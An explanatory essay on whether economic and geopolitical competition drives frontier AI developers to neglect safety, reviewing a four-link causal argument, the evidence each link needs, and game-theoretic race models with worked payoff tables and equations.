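# How economic and political pressure could drive an AI race and the neglect of safety: the causal chain and its evidence

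## The causal chain and what would count as evidence for it

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, build the most capable AI models. They compete for customers, investors, staff and chips, and the US and Chinese governments each want their own country to lead. For about a decade, researchers have argued that this rivalry makes AI more dangerous because developers who fear losing will hurry and so neglect safety, meaning the work of making AI systems less likely to cause serious harm.

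The argument combines four claims, which a single decision can illustrate. Suppose a company has finished training a new model and a rival is a few weeks behind. The company's engineers ask for another month to test whether the model could help someone build a weapon or escape its operators' control, and the managers have to decide whether to give it to them.

- Link 1 is the claim that money and state rivalry make it valuable to be first with advanced AI. The managers expect the first release to win the large customers and the next round of investment.
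- Link 2 is the claim that developers and states speed up because their rivals do. The managers would have granted the month if the rival had been a year behind.
- Link 3 is the claim that speeding up takes time, money or computing power away from safety. The managers find their month by cutting the tests, when they could have hired more testers or dropped a feature.
- Link 4 is the claim that the same pressures weaken or delay the rules that could correct this. No law requires the month of testing, because the company lobbied against one or because officials feared that a foreign rival would gain from it.

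Links 1 to 3 form a sequence, and a sequence is less certain than any of its parts. If each link had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true would be about 51 percent. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) require a separate argument for each step in every proposed route to an AI catastrophe, since evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole. Link 4 is partly separate from the sequence, because rivalry could tempt every developer to skip the month even in a country whose law makes them all take it.

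### Why a careful company might skip the month

A first-mover advantage is the extra profit or power that comes from arriving before rivals. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote it, list several sources of this advantage. The leader can patent its inventions or keep them secret, make it hard for users to switch, and secure chips, data and talent before they run short. But a company that comes second can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait until regulations are settled, and some scholars of other markets think these benefits often outweigh the leader's. Askell and colleagues concede that AI may offer no first-mover advantage, and present their work as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, deny that there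 is a race worth running between the United States and China.

A developer weighs the value of being first against the safety tax, which is the speed or performance it gives up by making a system safer. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* suggests a useful way to divide this tax. A safer system may perform worse than its competitors, cost more to build and run, or arrive later. The month of testing is a tax on arrival time, while a speed limit on a self-driving car, an example from Askell and colleagues, is a tax on performance. Their argument requires only that the money spent on safety would buy more speed elsewhere, even if safety work also adds some speed.

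Testing also benefits people outside the company. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person making the decision. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as the cars' buyers. A company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on preventing harm to others, whether or not it has a rival.

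Rivalry adds a second problem, which game theorists usually present as a prisoner's dilemma. Give the two companies in the example some invented payoffs, the company's first and the rival's second:

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Company skips | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever the rival does, the company gains a point by skipping testing, and the rival reasons the same way. Both therefore skip testing and get 2 points each, though both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both tested. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone. In a race to the bottom, competitors lower their safety effort step by step because the others do, although all would prefer a higher level. Armstrong and colleagues included this pattern in the first formal model of an AI race.

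Askell and colleagues write the choice in general form. Let *p* be the probability that the rival tests, and let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the company's payoffs when both test, when it tests alone, when it skips alone and when both skip. Testing is rational if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

With the numbers in the table, the left side is 1 + 2*p* and the right side is 2 + 2*p*, so no amount of trust in the rival makes testing worthwhile. Suppose instead that some customers refuse an untested model whenever a tested one is on sale, which cuts the payoff from skipping alone from 4 to 2.5. The right side becomes 2 + 0.5*p*, and the company should test if it thinks the probability that its rival will test is above two thirds. Game theorists call this milder game a stag hunt. Trust matters in it, and so does anything that lets a company prove what it is doing. Real developers also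 interact repeatedly and can punish or reward each other's conduct, which is why Askell and colleagues warn that single-round games tend to make the prospects look too bleak.

The table leaves out the distance between competitors, which affects how much pressure they face. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, defines competitive pressure as how much a competitor's probability of winning rises with its own investment in winning, while everyone else's investment stays fixed. This is the slope ∂*P*/∂*e*, where *P* is the probability of winning and *e* is the competitor's own effort. The slope is zero in a pure lottery, close to zero for a company so far ahead or behind that effort makes no difference, and steepest when competitors are nearly level. For example, a month's delay might cut a company's chance of being first from 80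 to 30 percent if its rival is two weeks behind, but only from 99 to 98 percent if the rival is a year behind. The incentive to hurry is roughly this slope multiplied by the value of the prize, so an enormous prize (Link 1) need not make anyone speed up (Link 2), and a study that only counts competitors may miss the pressure altogether.

One view is that competition lowers safety only where outsiders bear the harm, because informed customers will pay for their own protection. Dafoe replies that a competitor may also sacrifice its *own* safety to keep up, much as bidders waste money pursuing a prize in an auction where even the losers pay their bids. On Dafoe's account, harm to outsiders worsens the race to the bottom but isn't necessary for it. Dafoe's earlier essay *AI Governance* (2020) extends the point beyond safety, arguing that intense competition can erode anything people value, such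 as privacy, if keeping it reduces performance.

### The chain as its proponents state it

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, gives one of the fullest accounts of this causal chain in its chapter on an "AI race." It describes a military race and a corporate one. In the military race, leaders may accept a risk to everybody to avoid their own defeat. In one hypothetical example, commanders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of automated weapons and a 99 percent chance of losing a war without them, and they go ahead with the weapons. In the corporate race, companies with rigorous procedures are slower, so less scrupulous competitors overtake them, and even managers who want to take care are pressured into going along.

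The evidence offered for the corporate race comes mostly from three industrial disasters. Ford, under pressure from imported cars, planned to design and manufacture the Pinto in only 25 months, and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing rushed out an updated aircraft to compete with Airbus, and two crashes killed 346 people. In Bhopal, India, a Union Carbide subsidiary cut maintenance and training before a gas leak killed thousands.

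These cases show that the mechanism is possible, but they are weak evidence of how common it is, because Hendrycks and colleagues picked them for ending badly and did not count the manufacturers under pressure whose products were safe. Not all three cases show a race, either. The cuts at Bhopal came as profits fell, which looks more like a company short of money than one trying to beat its competitors. Ford's president, whom they quote as saying "Safety doesn't sell", put part of the blame on what buyers would pay for.

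Later versions of the argument keep its structure and add to it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) names both profit and rivalry between states as drivers. It argues that competition also favors AI systems that act more autonomously, so the race would change what kind of AI arrives as well as when. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that market competition or an arms race could encourage programmers to loosen restraints. It comes closest to Link 4 when it observes that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors.

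### Customers, liability and regulation

Askell and colleagues argue that older industries are less prone than AI to a race to the bottom on safety because they have had to bear more of the cost of their own failures. Drug companies, for example, gain a great deal from reaching the market early, but customers pay less for products they believe to be dangerous, courts make companies compensate the people they injure, and regulators forbid some risks outright. These pressures limit how far companies can cut safety to get ahead. Many people who run and staff AI companies also care about not hurting anyone, so the usual assumption that companies seek only profit describes a worst case.

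Askell and colleagues expect each force to be weaker for AI. Customers cannot judge the safety of a neural network, and the developer may not be able to either. Much of the harm would fall on third parties. A court can make a company pay only what it owns, so the company has little reason to care whether a disaster is just large enough to bankrupt it or ten times larger. Regulators had written few rules for AI in 2019, often lacked the technical knowledge they needed, and faced companies that could move abroad. If progress came in a sudden leap, a developer might gain its advantage before the market or the courts could respond.

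Financial pressure could also make developers more cautious. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses a model that the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric designed for polluting firms, in which either an accident or poor profits can bankrupt a firm. A firm takes more care than one with unlimited funds would if accidents are the main threat to its survival, but less if poor profits are. A developer that must impress investors every year to pay for its computing power probably resembles the second kind of firm, though a large technology company with other sources of income may not. The model also treats care only as a cost, but a chatbot that gives fewer dangerous answers may be a better product. Competition can therefore lead developers to improve the kinds of safety that customers notice while neglecting the risk of rare catastrophes that no customer has seen.

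### Too little compared with what

People who say that companies underinvest in safety are comparing the spending with a benchmark, but they do not always name it. Askell and colleagues use three benchmarks at different points: what a company would spend without competitors, what the companies would choose if they could all make a binding agreement, and what would be best for society.

A monopolist with no rival may still spend less on safety than society would want, because outsiders bear part of the harm. Spending below the social optimum therefore doesn't prove there is a race. Only a comparison with a world without the rivalry isolates its effect. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, makes that comparison in a theoretical model and finds that a single developer would choose a higher level of safety than two competitors would.

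Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covers the AI industry, writes in *My Cover Story in Jacobin* that the vast majority of the money spent on AI goes into making it more capable, autonomous and profitable. That may well be true, but a small share for safety doesn't by itself show neglect. Brakes are a small part of the price of a car, for example, and this doesn't mean that car makers neglect them. A safety budget is too small only if another dollar would prevent more than a dollar's worth of harm, or if the budget would have been larger without a rival. Safety spending is also hard to separate from other spending, because the same research often makes a model both safer and easier to sell.

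Some writers build the conclusion into their premises. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) (the letters stand for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) describes two competing economies. Each one's security is its own AI capability minus the other's, with the other's weighted by a "rivalry coefficient" ψ:

*U*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ − ψ*m*ⱼ.

The formula does not include safety. If safety work slows the growth of capability, the two actors will choose less safety than the global optimum, but actors with these preferences would skimp on it even if ψ were zero and they had no rival. The inequality therefore reflects the assumed preferences much more than any effect of rivalry. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further and assumes that racing involves giving risk reduction a lower priority than arriving first. This makes Link 3 true by definition, so no observation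 could count against it.

### Capitalism or any competition

People who accept all four links still disagree about the root cause. Lovely made the case against capitalism in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), arguing that the real divide is between people who want to make AI more profitable and people who want to make it more human. On this account, an obedient AGI is the perfect worker because it needs no wages and cannot join a union, and investors will pay almost any price to own it. Lovely has since expanded the argument into a book, *Obsolete*. Jacobin's review, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), describes the book as a study in political economy that proposes constraining the industry's power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites Leggett's related description of corporations as "machines that enforce a singleness of purpose".

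Others argue that any serious competition would do the same. Dafoe told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that technology only opens a door, and that military and economic competition "forces us through". The Soviet Union had no shareholders, yet it built nuclear and biological weapons, and it had the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk and the explosion at Chernobyl. Polborn opens with the state-run American and German atomic bomb projects of the Second World War, whose scientists worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The philosopher David Chalmers similarly told Lovely that socialist societies would also feel strong pressure to build AGI.

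Lovely answers that governments have to balance growth and military strength against stability and popular support, while a company can pursue profit and leave the risk to others. Lovely was also describing current conditions, in which companies run the leading projects. The argument has some merit, because private owners of computing power keep the returns on it, which gives them a stronger reason to accumulate it than most officials have.

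The two explanations make different predictions when there is a profit motive without a race, as with a profit-seeking monopolist, or a race without shareholders, as with two hostile state programmes. The Soviet record is evidence against the idea that abolishing profit would be enough, but neither it nor the wartime bomb projects can show that profit adds nothing. The question can stay open for Links 2 and 3, because both sides expect a close rival to reduce safety. It matters more for Link 1 and for remedies, since a public takeover of one country's AI companies would remove the shareholders but leave the foreign rival in place.

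### What would support each link

The ideal evidence for every link in the chain would compare what happened with what would have happened without the rivalry. Researchers can't observe what would have happened, so they have to find substitutes for it.

For Link 1, researchers can instead measure how much the runner-up loses. If developers that release a few months late end up with much smaller revenues or less investment, being first is valuable. The best evidence comes from cases where luck decided the order, because a better company may release earlier and also be richer for other reasons. Executives' statements that everything depends on winning are weaker evidence about the size of the prize, because such statements help them raise money. The statements are better evidence of what executives believe, or want others to believe.

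Evidence for link 2 must show that a company changed its plans in response to a rival. Two companies that release models in the same week may both be responding to cheaper chips or to a newly published technique. Records showing that a company moved a planned release from June to April after a rival's announcement would be much stronger evidence, particularly if companies without a close rival kept to their schedules.

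Evidence for link 3 must compare safety effort before and after the pressure rose, for models of similar capability. In the example, the company would have to test for less time when its rival was two weeks behind than when the rival was a year behind. Total spending is a poor guide, since a growing company can spend more on safety every year and still spend less time on the safety of each model. More testing can also be misleading if the newer model is more dangerous and needs it. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by assigning competition at random in an experiment, but such experiments usually involve volunteers and small stakes.

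Testing Link 4 requires estimating which rules would have passed if nobody had feared losing the race. Lobbying records show effort, but not whether it changed a vote, and a legislator may reject a bill because it is badly written. The most telling cases are rules that had enough support to pass, but whose text or date changed after a company or an official cited a rival.

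## Models in which developers choose between speed and safety

Economists and other theorists use models to study when rivalry would make developers neglect safety. They specify what each developer wants, knows and can choose, then calculate what it would do if its rivals reasoned the same way. In the simplest models, each developer makes one main decision: how much care to take, how to divide its budget, or whether to release a product now or later.

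### Teams that trade care for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. The model has five rules.

- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
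- A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams.

A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an *e* of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *e* can describe ordinary business interests as well as hatred. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) reuses these terms and notes that a firm may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because the first-mover advantage is small, or because a disaster would damage the economy the firm depends on. In a commercial race, then, *e* is roughly what a firm loses by coming second, which Link 1 covers.

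The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. A team that drops all precautions gains one point. If μ is 10, the average gap between two teams is more than three points, so cutting corners seldom changes who wins. If μ is 0.5, a team with no precautions beats a fully careful one, however capable the careful one is.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation, because groups knew what money and knowledge they had but not how hard AI would be to build. The teams are then all in the same position, so in a symmetric equilibrium they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. To find *s*, consider a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

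The team's score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. This holds for any number of rivals, because adding rivals gives the team more to overtake but makes each one less likely to be the only one ahead. The AI works with probability *s* whichever team wins, and the team values its own success at 1 but a rival's at only 1 − *e*. Winning in place of a rival is therefore worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, and the expected gain is ε*se*/μ.

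Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The expected loss is ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the loss balance, so

*se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*).

When μ is equal to *en* or larger, no team gains on balance by cutting safety, so every team chooses *s* = 1 and the probability of disaster is zero. When μ is below *en*, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*).

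Adding teams makes this race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, which lowers its expected loss from taking risks. When μ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level *s* of 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 1/2. Five teams choose *s* = 1/5, and the risk rises to 4/5. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, however, *en* equals μ and the risk is zero.

The rivals invest less in safety than they would if they chose together. In equilibrium, two teams with *e* = 1 each expect a payoff of 1/4, because each wins half the time and its AI works in half of those cases. If both could promise full safety, each would expect 1/2. A single team with no rival would also choose full safety, because it has nothing to gain from a higher score. The example supports Dafoe's point that a race to the bottom doesn't require harm to outsiders. When *e* is 1, the losing team gets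 nothing whether the winner's AI works or causes a disaster.

### Knowing who is ahead

Teams that know their own capability, but not their rivals', behave differently according to their strength. The same balancing of gain and loss gives a team of capability *x* a safety level of

*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams make up for their weakness by taking risks. With two teams and *e* = 1, for example, a team of capability 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4, while one of capability 0.2 chooses 0.1. Averaging over the possible winners gives a disaster risk of

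1 − μ*n*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1))

as long as μ is below *en* − *e* + 1 (μ*n* here means μ times *n*).

If all developers know each other's capability, only the gap Δ between the leader and the runner-up matters. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth at most *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so it stays behind as long as *se* is no more than Δ. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore Δ/*e*, so a leader with a close rival takes large risks.

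With μ = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 5/9 | 5/12 |

In this model, teams' ignorance of their capabilities is always at least as safe as knowledge. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and rivals that know they are close take more risks to get ahead. Whether private or public knowledge is more dangerous depends on the level of enmity between teams, as the last row shows.

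Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk of disaster is about 4.7 percent with two teams and about 4.0 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams. The exception is narrow, because two teams are safer than five if μ is below about 3.8. And if the teams in the same example learn each other's capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the risk from about 12 to 27 percent. Splitting up a large developer would therefore be a poor safety policy unless the resulting teams could be kept from learning each other's capabilities.

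### Firms that divide a fixed budget

A team in this race saves time by cutting safety but has no budget to allocate. Real developers have to divide chips, staff and money among competing uses, and *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this choice. Each firm splits its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which delays its AGI but lowers the chance that the AGI causes an existential catastrophe ("doom").

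In this model, dividing the same industry-wide pool of resources among more firms increases total speed, and with it the risk of doom once AGI arrives, because firms move money from safety to speed.

In a common textbook formula for contests, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. A firm with no rivals wins however slowly it goes. If one of two equal firms becomes 10 percent faster, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 52.4 percent, a relative increase of about 5 percent. If one of ten equal firms does the same, its chance rises from 10 to about 10.9 percent, a relative increase of about 9 percent. The same increase in speed therefore raises a firm's chance of winning by a larger proportion when it has more rivals, while the firm still benefits from its spending on safety only if it wins.

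Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which firms race to AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for the firm that gets there. Below that size, the expected value is positive.

Some invented numbers make this less strange. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, and doom costs every firm 150 no matter who causes it. If the probability of doom is *d*, reaching AGI is worth

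100(1 − *d*) − 150*d* = 100 − 250*d*,

which is positive until *d* reaches 40 percent. More firms push *d* up, and the critical market size is the number of firms at which it passes that point. If *d* is 50 percent, reaching AGI is worth −25, so every firm would prefer that nobody did it. But a firm that lets a rival get there first still has a 50 percent chance of losing 150 and has no chance of the prize, which is worth −75. It does better to keep racing.

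Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, that firms would race in these conditions "because other firms are racing." This could explain why some executives warn about catastrophe and call for regulation while spending billions on faster development, since a firm caught in such a race would welcome a rule that slowed everyone. But an executive might say the same things to gain publicity or to burden smaller competitors, so the statements alone don't show that the industry has passed the critical size.

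The result assumes that rivals will reach AGI whether or not the firm takes part. That is plausible in a market with ten strong developers but less so with two, where one firm's withdrawal could delay AGI by years. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method, treating investment in AGI as an option that a firm can exercise now or later. It describes a "suicide region" in which competition leads firms to invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose money. It also finds that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment, even when the possible harm is existential.

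In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but its effect on the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. When there are few firms, developers can put some of the extra resources into safety and the risk can fall, but in a crowded market the extra resources raise it. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry.

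### Firms that choose when to release

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms choosing whether to delay a release for testing. Each firm has a product that may be unsafe. It can release the product in the first of two periods, or spend that period on beta testing (trials before release) and decide in the second whether to release it.

The product is unsafe with probability λ. A safe product earns a monopolist 1 per period. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe in the period of its release and costs the firm *L* in liability, after which the firm can withdraw it. Firms that release at the same time split profits and liability. A beta test detects an unsafe product with probability β and never flags a safe one. If one firm releases a safe product a period before the other, it keeps a market share of *k*, which is more than half.

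The last parameter, ρ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the safety of the two firms' products is correlated. Choi and colleagues expect some correlation because developers adapt many AI systems from the same few models, so the systems share flaws.

In this model, a race to the bottom is an outcome in which both firms release in the first period although their combined profit would be highest if neither did. This can happen only if an immediate release loses money on average in its own period, which requires λ, the probability that the product is unsafe, to be above 1/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the liability as a multiple of one period's profit. This threshold is 50 percent when liability equals one period's profit and 1 percent when liability is 99 times that profit.

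The table gives each firm's expected profit in two cases. Both cases assume *L* = 1, equal weight on the two periods and perfectly correlated risks (ρ = 1). In the left column, the product is 55 percent likely to be unsafe, the test is perfect and an early firm keeps 80 percent of the market. In the right column, the product is 60 percent likely to be unsafe, the test catches three quarters of unsafe products and an early firm keeps 60 percent of the market.

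| What the firms do | Perfect test, large head start | Weaker test, small head start |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.225 each | 0.069 each |
| Both release early | 0.175 each | 0.100 each |
| One releases early | 0.260 | 0.040 |
| The other waits | 0.090 | 0.160 |

The left column is a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that releases alone expects to lose 0.1 in the first period (0.45 − 0.55) and earn 0.36 in the second (0.8 × 0.45), for a total of 0.26, which is more than the 0.225 it would get if both firms waited. Releasing is also the better choice if its rival releases. Both firms therefore release a product early, even though it is probably unsafe, and each earns less than if both had tested.

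With a perfect test, this outcome occurs when the head start is worth more than the expected first-period loss from an early release. The expected loss is λ*L* − (1 − λ). The value of the head start is the probability that both products are safe, multiplied by the extra market share *k* − 1/2 and by the weight on the second period. In the left column, the expected loss is 0.1 and the head start is worth 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.135.

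- If the benefit exceeds the cost, both firms release early whatever they expect of each other.
- If the benefit lies between half the cost and the whole cost, each firm releases early only if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues attribute a race of this kind to FOMO, the fear of missing out. It is a stag hunt.
- If the benefit is less than half the cost, both firms wait, as they would if they coordinated.

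The middle case arises because firms that release together share the first-period loss. Changing one number in the left column can change which case applies. If the two products' risks are independent, the chance that both are safe falls to about 20 percent, the benefit falls to 0.06, and only the fear of missing out can start a race. If the risks stay correlated but a firm that releases early keeps only 60 percent of the market, the benefit falls to 0.045 and no firm races.

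Correlation between the safety of rival firms' products strengthens the race here. A firm whose own product is safe can expect its rival's to be safe too, so it is more likely to face a competitor later, which makes a head start more valuable.

The right column shows the opposite problem. The test is now weak enough that the firms would learn something from a public release, and because the risks are perfectly correlated, one firm's release would reveal the safety of both products. Each firm therefore wants the other to release first. A firm earns 0.16 if it waits while its rival releases, but only 0.04 if it releases alone, so both wait. They earn 0.069 each, less than the 0.1 they would have earned by releasing together.

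In the general case, with liability equal to profit and the two periods weighted equally, Choi and colleagues find that the effect of competition depends on the product's risk and the first-mover advantage. If the product has a 60 percent chance of being unsafe, races to the bottom can occur when a firm that releases early keeps more than 75 percent of the market. With a smaller first-mover advantage, the firms may wait too long instead. If the risk exceeds about 73 percent, neither firm releases early whether they compete or coordinate, so competition causes no distortion. These boundaries assume that the firms settle on the better outcome when two are possible, and races are more common if the fear of missing out is taken into account.

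The firms stop racing when the danger they expect to pay for is great enough, so a firm that underestimates λ, or that could never pay for the harm it might do, would keep racing past the point where it stops in the model. "Waiting too long" means waiting longer than is best for the firms' profits. When the harm to society is very large and the periods carry equal weight, society is better off if both firms wait, so the free-riding in the right column would be beneficial.

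The assumption that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product also limits the harm to one period. This assumption fits a faulty chatbot or self-driving car better than an AI that has escaped its developer's control. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out how much firms invest in safety. The model is relevant to Link 3 only because the time a firm spends testing before release is a form of safety effort.

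### One prize, one decision and a fixed safety tax

The team model and the divided-budget model both assume a race with a single finish line. Competition so far looks different for foundation models, the large general systems behind products such as chatbots. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reported in 2026 that the lead in AI capabilities had repeatedly changed hands or been challenged, while performance improved and prices fell. It still saw serious risks to competition elsewhere in the industry.

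AGI may not follow that record. RAND, an American research organisation, sets out two views. One is that rivals will imitate and invest until an early lead wears away, as they have with past technologies, though how long this takes is uncertain. The other is that AGI could differ from earlier technologies in ways that make a lead permanent. Whether a lead lasts matters a great deal in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, because it affects how much a team loses by coming second. For two teams with μ = 1 and no information, halving that loss reduces the risk of disaster from 50 percent to zero.

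In the model, only the team that wins the single prize can cause a disaster, so the danger ends if the first AI is safe. If the second and third teams to finish could also cause disasters, a careful winner would not be enough to prevent one, and the number of teams would matter even after the race had a winner.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of competing for a prize from the effect of shared danger. In an illustrative scenario, three labs race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power the labs put into research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 percent. The contest for the prize accounts for 65 percent of the difference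 in risk, averaged over the order in which the two effects are removed. That share falls to 44 percent if the risk from racing is 25 percent instead.

These percentages come from a model in which Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. They do not measure the real industry. If labs would devote that much to research for other reasons, such as cheap chips or ordinary customer demand, the prize explains less of their choice. The model still suggests that reducing what a lab loses by coming second could slow a race, even if labs continued to ignore most of the harm they might cause to others.

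A more obvious simplification in the model of Armstrong and colleagues is that each developer chooses only once. As Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin*, this means a developer can't watch what its rival does and respond. In models with repeated choices, a developer can stop when its rival stops, or continue because its rival continued.

The safety tax, or the score a team gives up for each unit of safety, also affects how much safety teams choose. In the race between teams, this tax is one point. If it is *t* points instead, the same balancing of gain and loss gives *s* = μ/(*t* · *e* · *n*), so halving the tax doubles the safety they choose. For the two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, halving it from one point eliminates the risk of disaster. If safety work made a system more capable or easier to sell, *t* would be negative and competition would push developers towards safety.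 *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), which models two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology, also allows the sharpness of the trade-off to vary.

These models assume that speed and safety conflict, either by subtracting safety from a developer's score or by splitting a budget between the two. They therefore show that Link 3 is coherent, but not that it holds. Given that assumption, rational rivals would choose anything from no precautions to complete safety, depending on parameters that have to be measured.

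Splitting a developer's budget only between speed and safety is open to question, because the developer also uses a large part of its computing power to serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator who can take extra computing power for safety from either customers or capability research. Taking it from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. In the baseline scenario, doing so early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, which is within one percentage point of the result for the best rule tested that also slows capability research. The developer would then lose revenue rather than speed, but a company that needs revenue to pay for its next model might find that just as hard to give up.

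A race can also reduce safety effort without any lab cutting the share of computing power it devotes to safety. In the 18-month race that Gan describes, that share is 5 percent, the same as under the 69-month common rule, but labs reach the most dangerous systems after about a quarter as many months of safety research.

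## Models in which developers choose their speed over time

In these models, unlike in the single-choice models, developers can respond to one another, so fear of what a rival will do next can slow them down as well as speed them up. The models mainly concern Link 2. Most of them keep safety effort fixed, so the danger is that capability outpaces safety.

### Two firms that can watch each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety, which stands for things like alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm's capability is at or below the safety level. Once it passes that level, a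 disaster becomes possible, which would permanently end both firms' profits. The danger continues during a pause until safety catches up.

Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at the smaller rate β with its rival's. If both race, each firm's profit therefore grows at α − β.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and with safety, and each earns 1 a year. They could both pace, which here means advancing exactly as fast as safety does. Their profits would then grow at *g*(α − β) with no danger, and at a discount rate of *r* each firm would be worth

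1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow faster but a disaster may end them. A constant hazard λ works like an addition to the discount rate, so each firm is worth

1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing together is worth more than racing together when the hazard λ is above (1 − *g*)(α − β). For example, if *r* = 0.10, α − β = 0.05 and *g* = 0.5, pacing is worth 1/0.075, or about 13.3, and racing is worth the same when λ = 0.025. Two firms that could sign a binding agreement would therefore pace if racing carried a hazard above 2.5 percent a year.

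A firm acting alone would keep racing at that point. If its rival will race regardless, a firm that slows down gives up growth and loses ground. It reduces the danger only if it is ahead, because the hazard depends on the more capable firm. If a leader slows to the speed of safety while its rival catches up, its profit grows at *g*α − β, compared with α − β if it races. The leader therefore gains by slowing down alone only if λ is above (1 − *g*)α. If α is 0.15 and β is 0.10, which fits the numbers above, that threshold is 0.075, three times as high.

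| Hazard per year | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 13.3 | 16.7 | Only racing |
| 5 percent | 13.3 | 10.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 10 percent | 13.3 | 6.7 | Only pacing |

The last column covers strategies that depend only on where the two firms and safety currently stand. At 5 percent, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. As in a stag hunt, each firm paces if it expects the other to and races if it doesn't. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down until an unresponsive rival catches up gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, while one that races at once gets 0.3448. Slowing down lowers the leader's payoff by only about 1.5 percent, but a profit-maximizing firm still wouldn't do it.

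Each firm can help deter the other from racing by pacing as long as the other does and threatening to race forever if the other races. This threat is credible in the middle range of hazards, because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. At low hazards it deters neither firm, since both would rather race anyway.

Restraint also has to start in time. Suppose the hazard is 5 percent and the firms are tied but already past the safety level. With the numbers above, they would pause if safety could catch up within about 4.6 years. If catching up took longer, they would race, because by waiting they would lose too much growth and be exposed to danger for too long.

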